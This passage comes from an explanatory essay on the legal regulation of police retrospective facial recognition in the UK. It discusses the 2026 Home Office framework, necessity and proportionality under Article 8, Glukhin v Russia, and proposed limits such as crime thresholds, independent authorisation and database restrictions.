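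The consultation ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Respondents disagreed about how far the law should go. The data protection regulator, the ICO, argued in *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) that data protection law must remain central. It probably will, but the Court of Appeal found in *Bridges* that it was not sufficient by itself. Big Brother Watch wanted the framework to cover RFR and operator-initiated searches as well as live cameras.

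Asress Gikay, a legal scholar at Brunel University, favours incremental reform over the bans and moratoriums others have proposed. Gikay (2026) recommends an independent body to set and enforce standards, with a single place for people to take complaints and seek redress. Such a body would address the enforcement problem more directly than a better-written policy could, if it could inspect searches without waiting for a complaint. Incremental reform would also let police keep a tool that solves serious crimes. Murray, by contrast, has called for a moratorium until the research on harm is complete. The choice between the two approaches depends partly on how much harm searches do before reform arrives, and incremental reform has been slow. The Home Office promised to respond to the consultation within 12 weeks, but responded almost nine months after it closed.

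On 4 November 2026, the Home Office announced a new statutory framework for police and other public bodies, with specific powers and obligations for those who use the technology. A new independent body will take over and expand the work of the existing oversight bodies. It will be able to seek an injunction to stop a force from using a technology, though the Home Office expects this only in extreme cases. The government will write a statutory code of practice in consultation with the new body, and the law will require independent testing for bias.

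The most specific rule in the announcement is that police may use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area". This answers the "where question" for live cameras, but only loosely, since wanted people could be present in most town centres. The rule makes no sense for RFR, because a suspect's current location is irrelevant to whether a picture from last month matches one on file. Read literally, it would rule out RFR, which the government can't intend because the same announcement promotes a new algorithm for RFR. The announcement has no equivalent rule on whose face police may search for, or in which collections of images.

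Such a rule may still appear in the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new framework. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomes the plan but notes that the government has yet to explain, among other things, how the law will define necessity and proportionality, whether the new body will have enough resources, and which safeguards will be in the Act and which in the code. When the commissioner, William Webster, published the statement on 17 November, the Bill had not yet come before Parliament.

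The effect of the new powers on RFR will depend largely on whether they replace the old ones or add to them. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, proposed an exclusive statutory basis, under which police could use these technologies only if they met the framework's criteria. Without such a provision, police could continue to run any search the Act did not mention under the common law and their own policies.

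## How should necessity and proportionality be judged?

A search can have a sound legal basis and still be unjustified. The necessity test is meant to identify the searches whose benefits justify the harm to people's rights. Murray asks in his article whether the test, as courts now apply it, is adequate for retrospective facial recognition. He examined similar questions in earlier writing about live cameras and communications data.

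### What police would have to show

An interference with Article 8 is "necessary in a democratic society" if it answers a "pressing social need", is proportionate to its aim, and rests on "relevant and sufficient" reasons. In *Using Human Rights Law to Inform States’ Decisions to Deploy AI* (2020), Murray turned this test into questions and argued that the state should record its answers before it uses a tool. His example was live facial recognition, but the questions also suit retrospective facial recognition.

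A force first has to state a specific objective. "Preventing crime" is too broad because it describes nearly all police work, whereas "identifying burglars from doorbell footage" would probably be specific enough. The force then has to show that the objective is important. The need to prevent murder, for example, is much greater than the need to detect petty theft. It also has to set out how it will use the tool, including who will see the results and whether other software will analyse them. If it later wants to use the tool for something else, it has to repeat these steps.

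The assessment must also consider alternatives to RFR. If officers could probably identify a suspect by showing the picture to shop staff, RFR adds little. Murray thinks savings in time and money should count in a tool's favour if police could already do the same thing by other means. They should arguably not count if the tool is a step change, which he describes as something that would have been impossible "even with significantly increased resources".

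RFR is hard to classify in this way. Suppose an officer could check one custody image per second. Checking 19 million would take more than 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. A force might do that for a notorious murder. But police would need about 900,000 officers, several times as many as the UK has, to do it for all 291,341 searches in the inspectorate's latest annual count. RFR is therefore a faster way of doing something that was just about possible before for the gravest crimes, but a new power for shoplifting cases.

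High costs used to limit surveillance even without a written rule. Murray and Fussey (2019), in *Bulk Surveillance in the Digital Age*, quote the US Supreme Court's observation that following a suspect for a long time was once "difficult and costly", so police rarely did it.

Murray and Fussey also show how hard it is to prove that a surveillance tool is necessary. They examined the British intelligence agencies' case for collecting communications data in bulk (records of who contacted whom, when and from where). The agencies reported that this data had played a significant part in every major counter-terrorism investigation of the previous decade. But in some of the case studies, the agencies already knew several suspects and could have used targeted surveillance on them, so the main benefit of bulk data may have been speed. Murray and Fussey still took the agencies' claims seriously, because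 investigators combine many sources and can seldom credit a success to one of them.

The evidence for RFR has the same weakness. Even without RFR, officers or the public might have recognised some of the 127 people arrested after the August 2024 disorder. Police could produce better evidence by delaying RFR for two weeks in a random sample of less urgent cases and counting how many suspects they identified by other means. They could also record, for each type of offence, how many searches led to a charge and how many led officers to the wrong person.

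### One search or the whole system

Even with good evidence of the benefits, a court might leave out much of the harm. It would usually weigh the value of a search against its effect on the person who complained. That effect is close to zero for someone whose picture is in the database but who never appears in a list of candidates. If every search covers the whole PND, the software compares each person's face with a probe image about 800 times a day without them noticing. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal refused to add such effects together. Under that approach, it makes little difference whether the police search a thousand faces or 19 million.

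But the chilling effects that most concern Murray come from what people know police can do, not from any single search. Rautenberg and Murray warn that the harm may be irreparable if the law cannot take account of these gradual effects. Murray and Fussey argue that courts must also look beyond privacy, because surveillance can weaken political opposition and so affect people the state never watches. According to the description of their book *Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025), Fussey and Murray use the term "compound human rights harm" for the multifaceted impact of surveillance and propose a due diligence framework for police use of facial recognition.

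In their work on communications data, Murray and Fussey proposed assessing necessity at two levels, which they took from a 2016 European Court ruling against Hungary. The state must show that the capability is strictly necessary to safeguard democratic institutions, and then that using it is vital to the particular operation. They set a very high threshold for the first level, which organised terrorism or a serious threat to the power grid might meet. An ordinary murder would not, because it does not threaten the functioning of a democratic society and police have other ways to investigate it.

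Murray and Fussey were writing about data collected on virtually everyone, without any suspicion, so their bar fits searches of stored CCTV footage better than searches of custody images. Cameras film everyone who walks past, while a custody image search starts with a suspect and covers a narrower group of people. If the bar applied to all RFR, police could not compare a suspected murderer's picture with custody images, which would be very hard to defend.

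The two levels would be useful for RFR even with a lower threshold. A court could consider the harm to society when deciding whether police should have a capability at all, and for which crimes. It would not need to find that a single search for a burglar had deterred people from taking part in politics.

### *Glukhin v Russia*

The European Court of Human Rights considered the necessity of facial recognition in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), which concerned a protester. On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protest. Police found pictures of the protest on a public Telegram channel and identified Glukhin within two days. A week after the protest, they arrested him at an underground station. He said they told him that facial recognition cameras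 had recognised him. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration.

Identifying Glukhin from the Telegram pictures would have been RFR, and finding him on the underground would have been LFR. He could not prove that police had used either, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The court inferred that police had used both, partly because they had identified him so quickly and the government offered no other explanation. So if British police forces fail to log their searches, as Big Brother Watch alleges, they can't be sure that the lack of records will protect them in court.

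The court found violations of Article 8 and of the right to freedom of expression. It had strong doubts about the quality of the Russian law, which let police process biometric data for any offence, however minor, but it rested its decision on necessity. It considered the measures "particularly intrusive", so Russia needed a strong justification, especially because the data revealed Glukhin's political opinions. Russia could point only to a minor offence that involved no violence, damage or obstruction. The court found no pressing social need for the retrospective search, and still less for the live one.

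The judges also said that using facial recognition against peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect, and they did not ask for evidence that anyone had stayed away from a protest. This supports Murray's argument by showing that a court can consider harm to people other than the claimant, even when that harm is hard to prove. However, the judges required the highest level of justification for LFR, which gives less support to the idea that RFR is the greater threat.

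The ruling leaves police plenty of room to use facial recognition. The court declined to decide whether the technology is justified in general and accepted that fighting crime depends heavily on modern methods of identification. Cocito's *Glukhin v. Russia* (2024) concludes that the court considers the technology highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights. A British force with a detailed policy and a suspect accused of violence could easily distinguish its case from Glukhin's.

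### Three suspects and two databases

Suppose police have clear pictures of three people: a man suspected of murder, a man who stole £40 of meat from a supermarket, and a woman who led a peaceful march without notifying the authorities. The police could compare each picture with 19 million custody images or, if the Home Office agreed, with the passport photographs of over 45 million people. The table shows how a court would most plausibly judge each search if it took the wider harm into account.

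| Suspected of | Custody images | Passport photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | Justified | Probably justified if a custody search has failed |
| Shoplifting | Arguable | Very hard to justify |
| Leading a peaceful march without notice | Not justified | Not justified, with a greater chilling effect |

In the murder case, the need is as strong as it can be and the picture may be the only lead. Police should still search the custody images first, because that is less intrusive and may be enough.

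The shoplifter's case is harder to judge. Searching custody photographs takes few resources and affects other people only slightly, but it may be unnecessary if staff or local officers already know the man. The argument for searching is stronger if he is suspected of dozens of thefts. Searching passport photographs is harder to justify, since people supplied them in order to travel and most have never been arrested.

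A larger database also produces more false matches. In the National Physical Laboratory's tests, the current algorithm had a false positive rate of 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80, with about 180,000 images on file. If false matches increase in proportion to the size of the database, a search for someone who is not on file would return, very roughly, an average of three strangers from the custody images and seven from the passport photographs, and officers might wrongly suspect any of them of stealing meat.

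A court that followed *Bridges* closely might still allow the passport search for the shoplifter, because its effect on each passport holder is tiny. Murray's complaint about the test matters in practice because the court could well reach a different answer if it assessed the whole capability. It would then have to ask whether police should be able to identify almost anyone on camera, for any offence.

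The woman who led the march is in much the same position as Glukhin, so neither search of her face should be judged necessary and proportionate. The passport search would discourage other marchers more than the custody search would. At present, someone who has never been arrested can join a march knowing that a search of custody images will not find them. If police could search passport photographs, most adults would lose that protection.

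None of this would prevent police from identifying a marcher who threw a brick at someone. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, in guidance that the European Court of Human Rights quoted in *Glukhin*, accepts that police may use existing recordings to identify people at an assembly, but only those suspected of serious crimes.

### Does the test need to change?

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that human rights law need not evolve, because proportionality already allows courts to weigh wider effects. *Glukhin* supports that view, and so does a 2014 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice striking down a directive on retaining communications data. According to *New Data Security Requirements and the Proceduralization of Mass Surveillance Law* (2025), the court noted that the directive interfered with the rights of practically the entire European population, and found it disproportionate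 in all the circumstances. The court therefore judged a whole system of surveillance and considered how many people it affected.

But courts do not do this consistently. In 2021, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights considered the UK's bulk interception of communications and refused to find such systems disproportionate in principle. It let states decide whether to operate them and concentrated on safeguards. An article on the website Afronomicslaw reports that one critic, Zalnieriute, calls this approach "procedural fetishism". Under it, a state can keep a very intrusive system if its procedures are good enough. The sceptic is right that judges don't need a new test to consider the harm to society, but the existing test lets them avoid considering it.

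A more serious objection is that this harm is too uncertain to set against solved crimes. The woman Craig Walters attacked is a real person, but nobody can name the people who skipped a meeting because of RFR. In 2013, the US Supreme Court dismissed claims about the chilling effects of surveillance as speculative. Murray and Fussey accept that researchers struggle to measure what people did not do and to show that surveillance was the reason. One of the strongest studies they cite found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects fell by over 30% after Edward Snowden's revelations, but that was a reaction to worldwide news about internet surveillance.

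The benefits of retrospective facial recognition (RFR) are uncertain, as are its harms. A court that demands proof of the harm should also demand proof that police would not have caught the suspect without RFR. The state has to justify the interference, so gaps in the evidence should count against it at least as much as against the claimant.

This doesn't fully answer the objection. If judges may give an unmeasured harm whatever weight they like, the result will depend on which judge hears the case. Parliament is better placed to make this judgement because it can set a limit for a whole class of searches without calculating the harm of each one.

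### Which limits would help?

The most cautious option is a moratorium, which Murray has proposed and, according to Gikay, so has Big Brother Watch. A moratorium on every use of RFR would stop custody searches for violent offenders, where the argument for the technology is strongest. If it covered only the use of passport photographs and searches of stored footage for a known face, it would prevent the most worrying uses, and police would lose much less.

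A crime threshold would allow RFR only for sufficiently serious offences. Murray and Fussey note that the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 defines serious crime by a prison sentence of three years or more. Theft carries a maximum of seven years in England and Wales, so a threshold based on the maximum sentence could allow RFR in the case of the man who stole the meat, while one based on his likely sentence would not. Any threshold would also need exceptions, for instance to identify a dead body or find a missing child.

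Under independent authorisation, someone outside the investigation would decide whether to allow a search. The UN High Commissioner recommends independent authorisation, preferably by a judicial body, for facial recognition at assemblies. It would not be very expensive for RFR. If each of last year's searches took ten minutes to review, about 30 full-time staff could review them all. But people who review dozens of similar requests a day may stop looking closely, and urgent cases could not wait. It would be more sensible to require independent approval only for searches of passport photographs, stored footage and pictures of protests, and let a senior officer approve the rest.

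Gikay's proposed regulator could then check a sample of the routine searches. Under JUSTICE's proposal for an exclusive statutory basis, police could not avoid these limits by relying on the common law.

Limits on databases would reduce the harm of every search, including the justified ones. Murray and Fussey argue that the state should use bulk data only for the operation that justified collecting it. A similar rule for photographs would keep passport pictures out of police searches, perhaps with an exception for the most serious crimes. Police could also delete the custody images of people they never charged. They would sometimes miss a match with someone who later committed a crime, but Alvi Choudhury's picture would not have been in the database.
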